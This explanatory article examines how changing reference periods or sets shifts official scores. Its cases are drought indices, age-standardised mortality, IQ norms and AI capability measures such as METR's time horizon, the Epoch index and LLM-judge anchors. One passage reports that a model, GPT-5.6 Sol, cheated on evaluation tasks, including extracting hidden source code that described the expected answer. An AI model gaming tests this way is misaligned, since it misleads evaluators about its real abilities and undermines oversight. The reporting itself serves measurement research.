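Part of this would happen without any climate change. A rare dry spell that falls within both reference periods has more influence on a 30-year sample than on a 70-year one. It therefore tends to look less unusual against the shorter reference, and selecting days that were extreme against the longer one makes that difference more apparent. The regional pattern is stronger evidence of real change because it also appears when all days are included.

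The choice of reference period affects who gets help, because Drought Monitor categories trigger several federal aid programmes. One of them, for livestock farmers, paid more than $2.5 billion in 2012. If a region has become permanently drier, using a long reference period could lead to payments for conditions that are now common. In a region that has become wetter, farmers could miss out on aid in a year that is very dry by current standards.

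### Three references for the same droughts

*Effects of different reference periods on drought index (SPEI) estimations* (Kim et al., 2017) compared three choices of reference period on records from 1901 to 2014. The SPEI is a relative of the SPI that starts from rainfall minus potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that evaporation and plants could remove if enough were available. Kim and colleagues split the record into two 57-year halves and scored both against the whole record, then each against itself, and finally both against the earlier half.

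The table shows how much of each region was in drought, defined as a score of −1 or lower, during four well-known events.

| Drought | Reference: whole record | Reference: later half (1958–2014) | Reference: earlier half (1901–1957) |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia, 2000 | 33% | 27% | 39% |
| Europe, 2003 | 38% | 39% | 37% |
| United States, 2012 | 52% | 55% | 50% |
| West Africa, 1984 | 44% | 31% | 62% |

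The reference made little difference in Europe and the United States, where the balance between rainfall and evaporation had changed little or become slightly wetter. In West Africa, which had become much drier, the area in drought was twice as large when the reference was the earlier half as when it was the later half. With the earlier half as the reference, 14% of West Africa scored below −3, which happens about 0.1% of the time in a normal distribution. No part of the region scored that low with either of the other references. Um and colleagues caution that such a score can lie outside the range of the data used to fit the distribution, so its exact value means little.

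The effect on trends was even larger. About 90% of West Africa showed a significant drying trend, whether the shared reference was the whole record or the earlier half. When each half was its own reference, the figure fell to 40%, and to 20% in a second dataset. Giving each half its own average removes most of the difference between the halves.

Um and colleagues conclude that researchers studying recent droughts in drying regions should consider leaving recent years out of the reference. Hoylman and colleagues advise nearly the opposite, but they wanted to know how unusual a dry spell is today, while Um's team wanted to see how far conditions had moved from the past.

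The West African figures also depend on how the researchers estimated evaporation. Between the two halves, average annual rainfall fell by 32 mm and potential evapotranspiration rose by 112 mm, so over three-quarters of the drying comes from the evaporation estimate. That estimate relies mainly on temperature, and Um and colleagues acknowledge that changes in wind, humidity and sunshine may offset some of the effect of warming. They also had few weather stations before 1950, which may have made the earlier climate look less variable than it was and later droughts look more extreme.

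### Updating Europe's baseline

Replacing only part of the reference can also matter. The European Drought Observatory, a European Commission service, follows the international 30-year rule. In *The effects of non-stationarity on SPI for an operational drought monitoring in Europe*, Cammalleri, Spinoni and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of moving the observatory's baseline from 1981–2010 to 1991–2020, two periods that share 20 of their 30 years.

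For short rainfall totals, the threshold of −1 typically moved by 0.15. For totals over 9 or 12 months, the shift reached 0.6 in parts of southern Italy and eastern Europe. The classification of some droughts changed from "extremely dry" to "moderately dry", and the researchers warn that users could misinterpret the change. Totals over longer periods are more sensitive because wet and dry months partly cancel out, which leaves less random variation to mask a trend.

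A fixed 30-year baseline also became less accurate during the ten years it was meant to serve. The researchers compared it with a version of the SPI whose distribution changes over time. Neither baseline matched that version reliably for the whole decade. With updates every five years, the typical difference stayed below 0.25 for one-month totals and below 0.5 for 12-month totals across more than 80% of Europe. A difference of 0.5 would still change the drought category in many cases.

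### When does a drought become the climate?

Lisonbee and colleagues trace the dispute over references to 1986, when Thomas Karl recalculated an older drought index with different base periods. In many parts of the United States, the index changed enough to turn dry readings into wet ones or the reverse.

Supporters of recent references argue that an old one can make the word "drought" useless. In climate projections by Stevenson and colleagues, which the review cites, some regions change so much that a fixed definition classifies the entire late 21st century as a single drought. A farmer there would learn that every year is drier than the 20th century, but not which years are unusually dry for the 21st. Farmers also tend to plan around the past few decades, so a recent reference is closer to what they have prepared for.

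Critics reply that a recent reference period can hide a real loss of water. If a 30-year reference includes 20 dry years, the next dry year will look almost normal even though rivers and reservoirs hold less than before. NIDIS (2023), the US government's drought information system, points out that a temporary natural megadrought can last for decades and is very hard to distinguish from permanent drying caused by climate change. If the rain later returns, people who treated the dry decades as normal will have set the reference too low. NIDIS therefore recommends finding the cause of a trend before choosing the reference, and reviewing both periodically.

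Critics also object that 30 years is too short to estimate extremes. Nathaniel Guttman calculated in 1994 that a stable estimate of average rainfall takes about 30 to 40 years of data, while estimating the spread takes 40 to 50 and the shape of the extremes 60 to 70. Many later studies recommended 60 years or more on similar grounds. But these calculations assume a stable climate, as some of the studies acknowledge, so they don't show how much data to use if the distribution has changed.

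Lisonbee and colleagues illustrate the dispute with an invented location. Its driest year between 1900 and 1990 had 380 mm of rain. Three years between 1991 and 2020 had less than 355 mm, and 2021 had 355 mm.

| Reference for 2021 | Percentile | Drought category |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | about 3rd | extreme |
| Latest 30 years | about 9th | severe |
| Full record, adjusted for the drying trend | 10th to 20th | moderate |

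The 30-year result is especially fragile because one more dry year in the reference could change the drought category. Each year accounts for more than three percentage points, and the boundary between severe and moderate drought is near the 10th percentile.

The trend-adjusted option is meant to avoid the choice between using old data and having too little data. In Russo and colleagues' 2013 version, the gamma distribution's scale changes linearly over time. Rainfall from the 1920s still helps to estimate the distribution's shape, while the trend determines the level for the current year. The review counts at least 18 indices that adjust for changing conditions. Cammalleri and colleagues consider the existing methods too complex for routine monitoring. The methods' results also depend on the assumed form of the trend, so a temporary dry spell can make the estimate of current conditions too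 low.

The review finds no consensus and recommends choosing the reference according to the purpose. The full record suits questions about how extreme an event is historically. To predict damage, the reference should match the conditions the affected system was designed for. Hoylman and colleagues prefer recent data, but they similarly write that the choice must depend on how well the system can adapt. A farmer can change crops within a few years, but a reservoir built for the rainfall of the 1950s keeps the same capacity, so the same dry year can be ordinary for the farm and a serious shortage for the reservoir.

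### Death rates and the age of a population

Mortality statistics raise a different problem. The number of deaths per 100,000 people rises as a population ages, even if the risk of dying at each age stays the same. Direct standardisation removes this effect by applying each year's death rates to a population with a fixed age mix:

standardised rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

Each r is the death rate in one age group, or stratum, and each w is that group's share of the standard population. The weights add up to 1.

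For decades, American health statisticians used the age distribution of the 1940 population to weight death rates. Beginning with deaths in 1999, they used the projected population of 2000 instead. People aged 65 and over made up less than 7% of the old standard and nearly 13% of the new one. *Age Standardization of Death Rates* (Anderson and Rosenberg, 1998) describes the effects. The standardised death rate for 1995 rose from about 500 per 100,000 to over 900, although the number of deaths was the same. The ratio of Black to white death rates fell from about 1.6 to 1.4 because the new standard gave more weight to older people, among whom the relative gap was smaller.

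New weights can also reverse a trend if death rates move in different directions at different ages. This example uses the real weights with invented death rates.

| Age group | Deaths per 100,000, earlier year | Deaths per 100,000, later year | 1940 weight | 2000 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 150 | 100 | 73.34% | 65.15% |
| 45–64 | 800 | 800 | 19.81% | 22.21% |
| 65 and over | 5,000 | 5,400 | 6.85% | 12.64% |

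The standardised rate falls from 611 to 602 with the 1940 weights but rises from 907 to 925 with the 2000 weights. Both results are correct. The 1940 weights give more importance to the improvement among younger people, while the 2000 weights give more to the deterioration among older people. Only the rates for each age group show both changes.

Anyone who compared the rate published for 1998 with the one for 1999 would have thought that mortality had almost doubled. To prevent this mistake, statisticians recalculated earlier years with the new weights to produce a continuous series. They could do this because they still had the death rates for each age group.

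### Intelligence tests and ageing norms

An IQ score is a z-score on a different scale. The publisher gives a new test to a representative sample, sets the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15, and scores later test-takers against that sample. These norms may stay in use for 15 or 20 years.

Average performance on IQ tests rose for much of the 20th century, which inflated scores on tests with older norms. James Flynn's *The Mean IQ of Americans* (1984) compared the results of people who had taken two tests with norms from different years. They generally scored higher on the test with older norms, and the differences implied a gain of 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 3 points per decade. *The Flynn Effect* (2014), by Lisa Trahan and colleagues, pooled 285 comparisons and found an average gain of 2.3 points per decade.

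A difference of a few IQ points matters much more near a cut-off than near the average. An IQ of about 70 is a common criterion for diagnosing intellectual disability, alongside evidence of difficulties in daily life. If scores are normally distributed, 2.3% of people fall below 70 on new norms. After 20 years of gains at 0.3 points a year, everyone scores six points higher on those same norms, and only 0.8% fall below 70. When a new edition of the test updates the norms, the share below 70 almost triples.

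Tomoe Kanaya, Matthew Scullin and Stephen Ceci found this effect in nearly 9,000 special education assessments from American schools (*The Flynn Effect and U.S. Policies*, 2003). Children with scores near or just below the cut-off lost an average of 5.6 points when retested on a newly normed test. They were also more likely to be diagnosed with intellectual disability than similar children who retook the same test. A child's eligibility for support could therefore depend on whether the school had bought the new edition.

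The consequences can be even more serious in criminal law. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court prohibited the execution of people with intellectual disability. A defendant who scores 73 on 20-year-old norms might score about 67 on current ones, and American courts disagree about whether to correct for the age of the norms. The usual correction subtracts 0.3 points for each year since the test was normed, but this is an average gain that may not apply to a particular person or test. In some countries, including Norway, scores have stopped rising or begun to fall. Any single IQ score also has a margin of error of about five points.

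### Where the three cases differ

In all three fields, a new reference changed official results even though the rainfall, the deaths and the test-taker's answers stayed the same. The practical effects were greatest where a fixed threshold determined who received aid, a diagnosis or legal protection.

The fields differ in how easily they can correct old results. Drought researchers can recalculate every past score if they have the original rainfall data, and health statisticians can recalculate past rates if they have death rates by age. Psychologists have only an average conversion between editions of a test, based on people who took both, so they can't calculate exactly how someone would have scored on an edition they never took.

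The case for a recent reference is strongest for individual IQ scores, because they are meant to compare people with others of their own time, which old norms can't do. But new norms reset the average to 100 and hide the long-term rise in scores, which Flynn could measure only by comparing editions of the tests. For death rates, no standard population is uniquely correct, and a trend remains meaningful as long as every year has the same weights. Choosing a reference for drought is harder because officials use one score both to show how the climate has changed and to decide who needs help now.

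## AI capability series scored again on new task sets

AI researchers can restate a capability index against a new reference set, as health statisticians do with old death rates, if the old models are still available for retesting. Because the models don't change, a revision of the tests is a natural experiment in how the reference set affects a score.

The best-documented case is METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the number of hours a skilled human would need for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. The human time is a measure of task difficulty, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

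### How task times become a time horizon

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. The tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people are contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. When METR has no reliable human times, it uses an estimate.

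Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Many tasks belong to families of similar ones, so METR (2026) divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single task instead of 16 times as much.

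The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, it is

h₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would complete 96% of one-minute tasks, 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks. Success falls so slowly with task length that the 50% point is hard to locate.

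### The same models on a larger set of tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human time of another 53, leaving 102 unchanged. METR retested 14 of the 33 models it had scored before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

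The table gives the 50% horizons of seven models in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
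| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Most of the new estimates lie within the old intervals, but the comparisons between models changed. The later GPT-4's horizon was 57% longer than the earlier GPT-4's on the original suite, but the two are almost equal on the new suite. The ratio of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to GPT-5's fell from 2.1 to 1.5. The larger number of long tasks also narrowed the widest intervals. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

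METR changed its testing software at the same time, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the new tasks. To check the software's effect, METR ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o's horizon was 35% shorter with the new software and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 34% longer, though chance differences between runs explain part of that. On the new tasks, three models scored almost the same with either software. METR concludes that the new tasks and random variation caused most of the changes in horizons.

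### One table, three growth rates

METR also fits a straight line to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates. The slope gives the horizon's doubling time. The January table lists three very different doubling times, depending on the first year in the fit.

| Models released from | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year on the new suite |
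|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

These rates lead to different forecasts. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to a working month of 167 hours requires about five doublings, which would take 2.7, 1.8 or 1.2 years at the three rates on the new suite.

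The published intervals don't account for the choice of starting year. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts, which shows only how much the estimate depends on the particular tasks. On the new suite, the estimate from the fit starting in 2024 lies below the whole interval for the fit starting in 2023.

The fit from 2024 also rests on the fewest models. METR couldn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so the longest fit uses their old scores. The new suite has 11 models that led the field when they came out. A fit from 2024 loses both versions of GPT-4 from 2023, which leaves at most nine. METR gives no interval for this fit. A shorter span hurts precision twice, because there are fewer models and they are closer together in time:

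standard error of the slope = s / √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²)

Here s is the typical distance of the models from the line, dᵢ is each release date, and d̄ is the average date. If releases are evenly spaced, cutting the span from three years to two increases the standard error by about 84%.

The new tasks account for some of the apparent acceleration. They lowered the older models' scores and raised the newer ones', which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends. METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on the new suite, but that figure is the reduction in doubling time. The growth rate is 26% higher.

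The new tasks can't explain all of the faster growth, because fits that start in later years also show faster growth on the original suite. METR had already raised the possibility of a speed-up in its 2025 paper, based on only six models, and later models continued the faster trend. This is good evidence that growth sped up at some point, though nine models are too few to show whether the current doubling time is closer to three months or four. A forecast for the next year should give recent models more weight than GPT-2, but it should include both of the fits over shorter periods.

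Readers can easily lose track of which fit a number comes from. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a doubling time of four months to METR's original plot, but that plot showed seven months.

### Why the top of the scale is unstable

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR has measured human times for only five of those 31. Good tasks are hard to make, and one of the designers writes in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that the team made roughly the minimum number needed for acceptable error bars.

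To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Suppose a suite has 16 tasks of about 16 hours each. If a model solves eight, its horizon is about 16 hours. If it solves ten and β is 0.58, those tasks alone would put its horizon at about 38 hours, so two more successes, which could be luck, would more than double the estimate. In practice, results on shorter tasks also constrain the curve, but less and less as models improve. If a model solved every task, the data would set no upper limit on its horizon.

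Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, came close to this limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that its horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called the new suite nearly saturated, weeks after introducing it. Since May, METR has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

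A handful of tasks can greatly affect a model's horizon at this end of the scale. About 15% of the suite is public, and a model might have seen those tasks in training. When METR removed them, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons moved by only 5–10%. Almost all of the difference came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. Claude Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one task that Claude Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the model is simply good at this kind of task.

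Easy tasks can also distort estimates at the top of the scale. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its record had improved. Under the fitted curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very short task, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve and push the 50% point to longer tasks.

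### The March 2026 correction

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had flattened the curves in a similar way. When scoring how well a curve fit the data, its software subtracted a penalty proportional to β². Statisticians often use such penalties to prevent extreme estimates, but this one was strong enough to make every curve too shallow.

A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so a shallower curve that still fits those successes crosses 50% at a longer task. A weak model fails most tasks, so a shallower curve crosses 50% at a shorter one. The mistake had therefore exaggerated growth as well as the latest scores. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction, so it was at most about 15 hours before.

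The January table predates the correction, but the correction should change doubling times much less than horizons, because 20% is only about a third of a doubling. If the error grew steadily from zero to 20% over two years, correcting it would lengthen a doubling time of 88.6 days to about 92 days.

METR's comparison of other curves suggests that Claude Opus 4.6's official 12-hour horizon may still be too high. Researchers hid one family of tasks at a time and tested how well each curve predicted the results on those tasks. The curve that predicted best uses the same slope (β) for every model and puts Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over 8 hours. METR still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

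A scoring rule that hardly affected earlier models can greatly change the score of a newer one. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same test software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how it scored cheating attempts.

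### Errors that change the level but not the trend

The measure uses human times as its reference, and they are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimates made without a successful human attempt are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably include many that are actually shorter, so the horizons of the strongest models are probably too high. One attempted correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

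Such errors affect growth rates less. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this on METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised horizons by 28–47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version.

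An error that grows with task length could still affect the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, but he lacks the data to test this. Suppose the time an average professional needs rises twentyfold when METR's measured time rises tenfold. Horizons measured in average-professional hours would then grow 30% faster on a logarithmic scale, and a doubling time of 131 days would become 101 days. Overestimating the time needed for the longest tasks would have the opposite effect, so the direction of the total error is unknown.

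This is a good reason to trust METR's ratios between models more than its estimates in hours. One of the original paper's main authors also wrote, in a note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026), that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are.

### Longer and less tidy tasks

METR published another revision on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) draws on evaluations of public models and warns that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the updated plot includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

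Adding longer tasks addresses the shortage at the top of the scale. Adding open-ended tasks also changes what the scale measures, because earlier tasks had clear success criteria that a program could check. If models improve more slowly at work that requires judgment, including such tasks will slow the measured trend even though no model has got worse. Distinguishing the two effects would require separate results for the old and new kinds of task.

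### Linking models that never took the same test

METR uses human time as its scale and fits each model's curve independently, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' horizons. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, have no such scale, so a score of 60% on a mathematics test can't be compared directly with 60% on a coding test.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index to put many benchmarks on one scale. Its statistical model resembles METR's curve:

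expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. METR measures the difficulty of its tasks by how long they take humans. Epoch instead estimates C, D and α together from a large table of scores with many missing entries.

Models scored on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A second model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2 units higher than the old model's. It scores 12% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2 units above the second model's capability. If a new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, its capability is 4 units above the old model's,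 even though the two were never scored on the same benchmark.

As with Bradley–Terry strengths, someone has to choose the zero, and here the size of a unit as well. Epoch therefore sets two models by definition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model's position follows from

index = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

Fixing these two points makes different editions look comparable, but any error in estimating them carries over to other models' scores. If GPT-5's estimated lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrinks by 5% in a new edition, GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, while a model that was at 166 rises to about 168 without any new results of its own.

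Scores have sometimes changed little between editions. Epoch put OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one table and 142.7 in a later one, a difference equal to about ten days of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch measures. This is weak evidence about the newest models, which have been tested on fewer benchmarks and score outside the range between the two fixed points.

### When links fail

Linking assumes that a benchmark is equally difficult for every model of the same capability, but training data can break this assumption. Suppose the answers to the easy benchmark in the example above leaked into the second model's training data and raised its score from 88% to 95%. The second model would then appear 2.9 units above the old model instead of 2. This would make the hard benchmark look 0.9 units harder and widen the gap between the old and new models by 0.9 units, even though neither had seen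 the leaked answers.

Saturation, when scores are close to the maximum, also weakens a link. On a test of 100 questions, a capability estimate based on a score of 50% has a standard error of about 0.2 units when α is 1. At a score of 98%, the standard error is about 0.7, because one or two questions account for the whole difference between strong models. Mistakes in the answer key make saturation a bigger problem, since a perfect model may be unable to score 100%.

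The formula also gives each model only one number. If developers start training mainly for coding, a model can improve greatly on coding tests and barely improve elsewhere. Its position on the index will depend on which benchmarks it was tested on. More overlap between the tests would reveal this uneven improvement, but a single scale could not represent it.

### Company versions of the index

AI developers have begun to calculate the index from their own results, including those for unreleased models. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods differ, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI is progressing faster than the rest of the industry.

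Anthropic's version has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes from a review by METR, which had access to the company's internal data. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it included models that the company had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

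The comparison period also matters for safety policies that compare current progress with an earlier rate. METR notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was 20% slower than the typical rate, recent progress would be 1.5 times the typical rate, rather than 1.9 times the 2023 to 2025 rate.

Outsiders can't easily test these alternatives. ErnestScribbler could recalculate METR's time horizon because METR publishes data for both versions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

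### An average without a link

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, averages results from several benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index and 53 on version 4.3. An average isn't anchored to fixed reference points, so it falls when harder tests replace easier ones. For instance, in an index of ten equally weighted tests, replacing a test on which a model scores 95% with one on which it scores 15% lowers the model's average by eight points.

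This kind of index is easier to understand than Epoch's, and anyone with the individual results can recalculate it. But its scores are comparable only within one version. A newer model that scored 57 on version 4.3 would look weaker than GPT-6 Astra did on version 4.1.1, although it would be four points ahead of Astra on version 4.3. An old score is still useful if the publisher also reports that model's score on the new version.

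Sometimes a revision corrects the reference set instead of replacing it. Epoch did this in June 2026 with FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The second version addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest level, Tier 4, from 50 problems to 43. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when the level launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on the corrected version.

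Errors in an answer key matter much more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, a model that can solve 5% of the problems will score about 4%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, while a model that can solve all of them will score only 80%. The same errors that hardly mattered in 2025 could therefore have made progress appear to stop in 2026.

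### Choosing problems by date

New problems are another way to deal with leaked answers. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark introduced in 2024, collects problems from programming contests and records when each appeared, so readers can see how models score on problems from a chosen range of dates. If the range begins after a model's training data ends, the model can't have learned the answers from that data. The LiveCodeBench paper reports that DeepSeek's models did much worse on LeetCode contest problems that had appeared since September 2023 than on earlier ones, and suggests that the models may have been trained on some of the earlier problems.

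Choosing how many older problems to include in a test set is like choosing a window length, except that the risk is contamination instead of drift. The sixth release of LiveCodeBench had 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, of which 175 were new since the fifth release. Suppose a model's training data includes everything in the fifth release, and its true success rate on unseen problems is about 50%. Testing it on only the 175 new problems gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. Using the full set reduces the standard error to 1.5 points, but overstates the success rate if the model has memorized old answers.

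The better choice depends on how much the leaks raise the success rate on old problems. If they raise it by ten points, the full set overstates the model's ability by 8.3 points, so the small set is far more accurate. If they raise it by two points, the full set overstates ability by only 1.7 points and is the better choice. The two sets have the same typical error when the increase is about four points.

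A comparison of several models needs a window that begins after every model's training data ends, so the latest training cutoff determines how many problems are left. Giving each model its own window would keep more problems, but contests vary in difficulty from month to month, so a model could look better because its months were easier.

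## Experiments on the choice of comparison model

Dated problem sets help only when problems have correct answers. Many requests to a chatbot have none, so evaluators often score models by their win rates against an anchor, usually with another language model as the judge. The competing models never meet directly. If model A wins 60% of its comparisons with the anchor and model B wins 52%, the evaluator infers that A is better than B. (AILuminate, a safety benchmark, also uses a reference system, but compares violation rates instead of answers.)

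### Why a very strong or very weak anchor wastes data

A prompt helps to separate two models only if they get different verdicts against the anchor. Suppose A beats a mid-strength anchor on 55% of prompts and B beats it on 50%. If the evaluator switches to an anchor so strong that B wins only 5% of the time, A would win about 6% under the Bradley–Terry model. The table compares the two anchors on 750 prompts, assuming the results are independent.

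| | Mid-strength anchor | Very strong anchor |
|---|---|---|
| A's win rate | 55% | 6.0% |
| B's win rate | 50% | 5.0% |
| Standard error of the difference | 2.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Prompts on which A and B get different verdicts | 375 | 78 |

The strong anchor shrinks the difference between the models almost fivefold but only halves the standard error, so the evaluator would need nearly five times as many prompts to be equally confident that A is better. A very weak anchor has the same effect, because both models beat it almost every time.

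### An experiment with 22 anchors

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much the choice of comparison model, or anchor, affects rankings. They used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor on Arena-Hard v2.0, which has 500 difficult questions, mostly technical, and 250 creative writing tasks. Five open models served as judges: DeepSeek-V3, two versions of GPT-OSS and two of Qwen3. For each judge, the researchers compared the ranking from each anchor with the ranking from all pairs of models, and with a human ranking from Chatbot Arena.

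They measure agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, with a tau of 0.957 against the all-pairs ranking. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the pool, with 0.818. The all-pairs ranking therefore disagreed with the Gemma-anchored ranking on 5 of the 231 pairs and with the o3-anchored ranking on 21.

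According to the paper's summary, choosing the best anchor instead of the worst improved tau by up to 0.19 against the all-pairs ranking and up to 0.30 against the human one. The paper's tables don't fully agree, and the detailed results for one judge, GPT-OSS 120B, show a gap of 0.29 against the all-pairs ranking. Picking the best and worst of 22 anchors after seeing the results exaggerates the gap, since some of the variation is chance. But chance probably doesn't explain o3's results, because o3 was the worst anchor for all five judges against both rankings.

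The evidence against weak anchors is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick, a low-performing model, was the second-worst anchor when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge but better than average with both GPT-OSS judges, which may have ranked it differently. A weak anchor distorted the rankings much more when the researchers repeated the experiment with 11 models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts. Using Falcon 40B, an early open model, as the anchor put 11 of the 55 model pairs in the wrong order, compared with one pair for Mixtral 8x22B.

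As an anchor, o3 did so badly because it won too often. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. The judges also recorded whether each win was slight or clear, which helped to distinguish some of the losing models. Even with this distinction, an average pair of models got different verdicts on only 45% of prompts. The share rose to 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor on this measure.

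Ordinary win rates ignore the size of a win, so they separate models even less often. When the judge records only wins and losses, a prompt separates two models only if one beats the anchor and the other loses to it. At most about half of all pairs meet this condition, which happens when half the models beat the anchor and half lose to it.

These ties make Arena-Hard too small to separate similar models. Suppose A gets the better verdict on 55% of the prompts where A and B differ. An evaluator needs 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. That means 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the anchor and 1,372 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750. If A gets the better verdict on 60% of the prompts where they differ, totals of 251 and 341 are enough. A test that gives clear wins more weight than slight ones reduces the number of prompts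 needed, but an evaluator using an average anchor would still need 930 to detect the smaller difference.

The choice of anchor mattered at least as much as the choice of judge, which evaluators usually focus on far more. Replacing the worst judge with the best improved tau against the human ranking by 0.18, while replacing the worst anchor with the best improved it by 0.18 to 0.30, depending on the judge. Even when judges compared all pairs, their rankings had a tau of only 0.33 to 0.51 against the human ranking, so about a quarter to a third of the pairs were in the opposite order. A good anchor mainly helps to reproduce the ranking that the judge would give by comparing all pairs.

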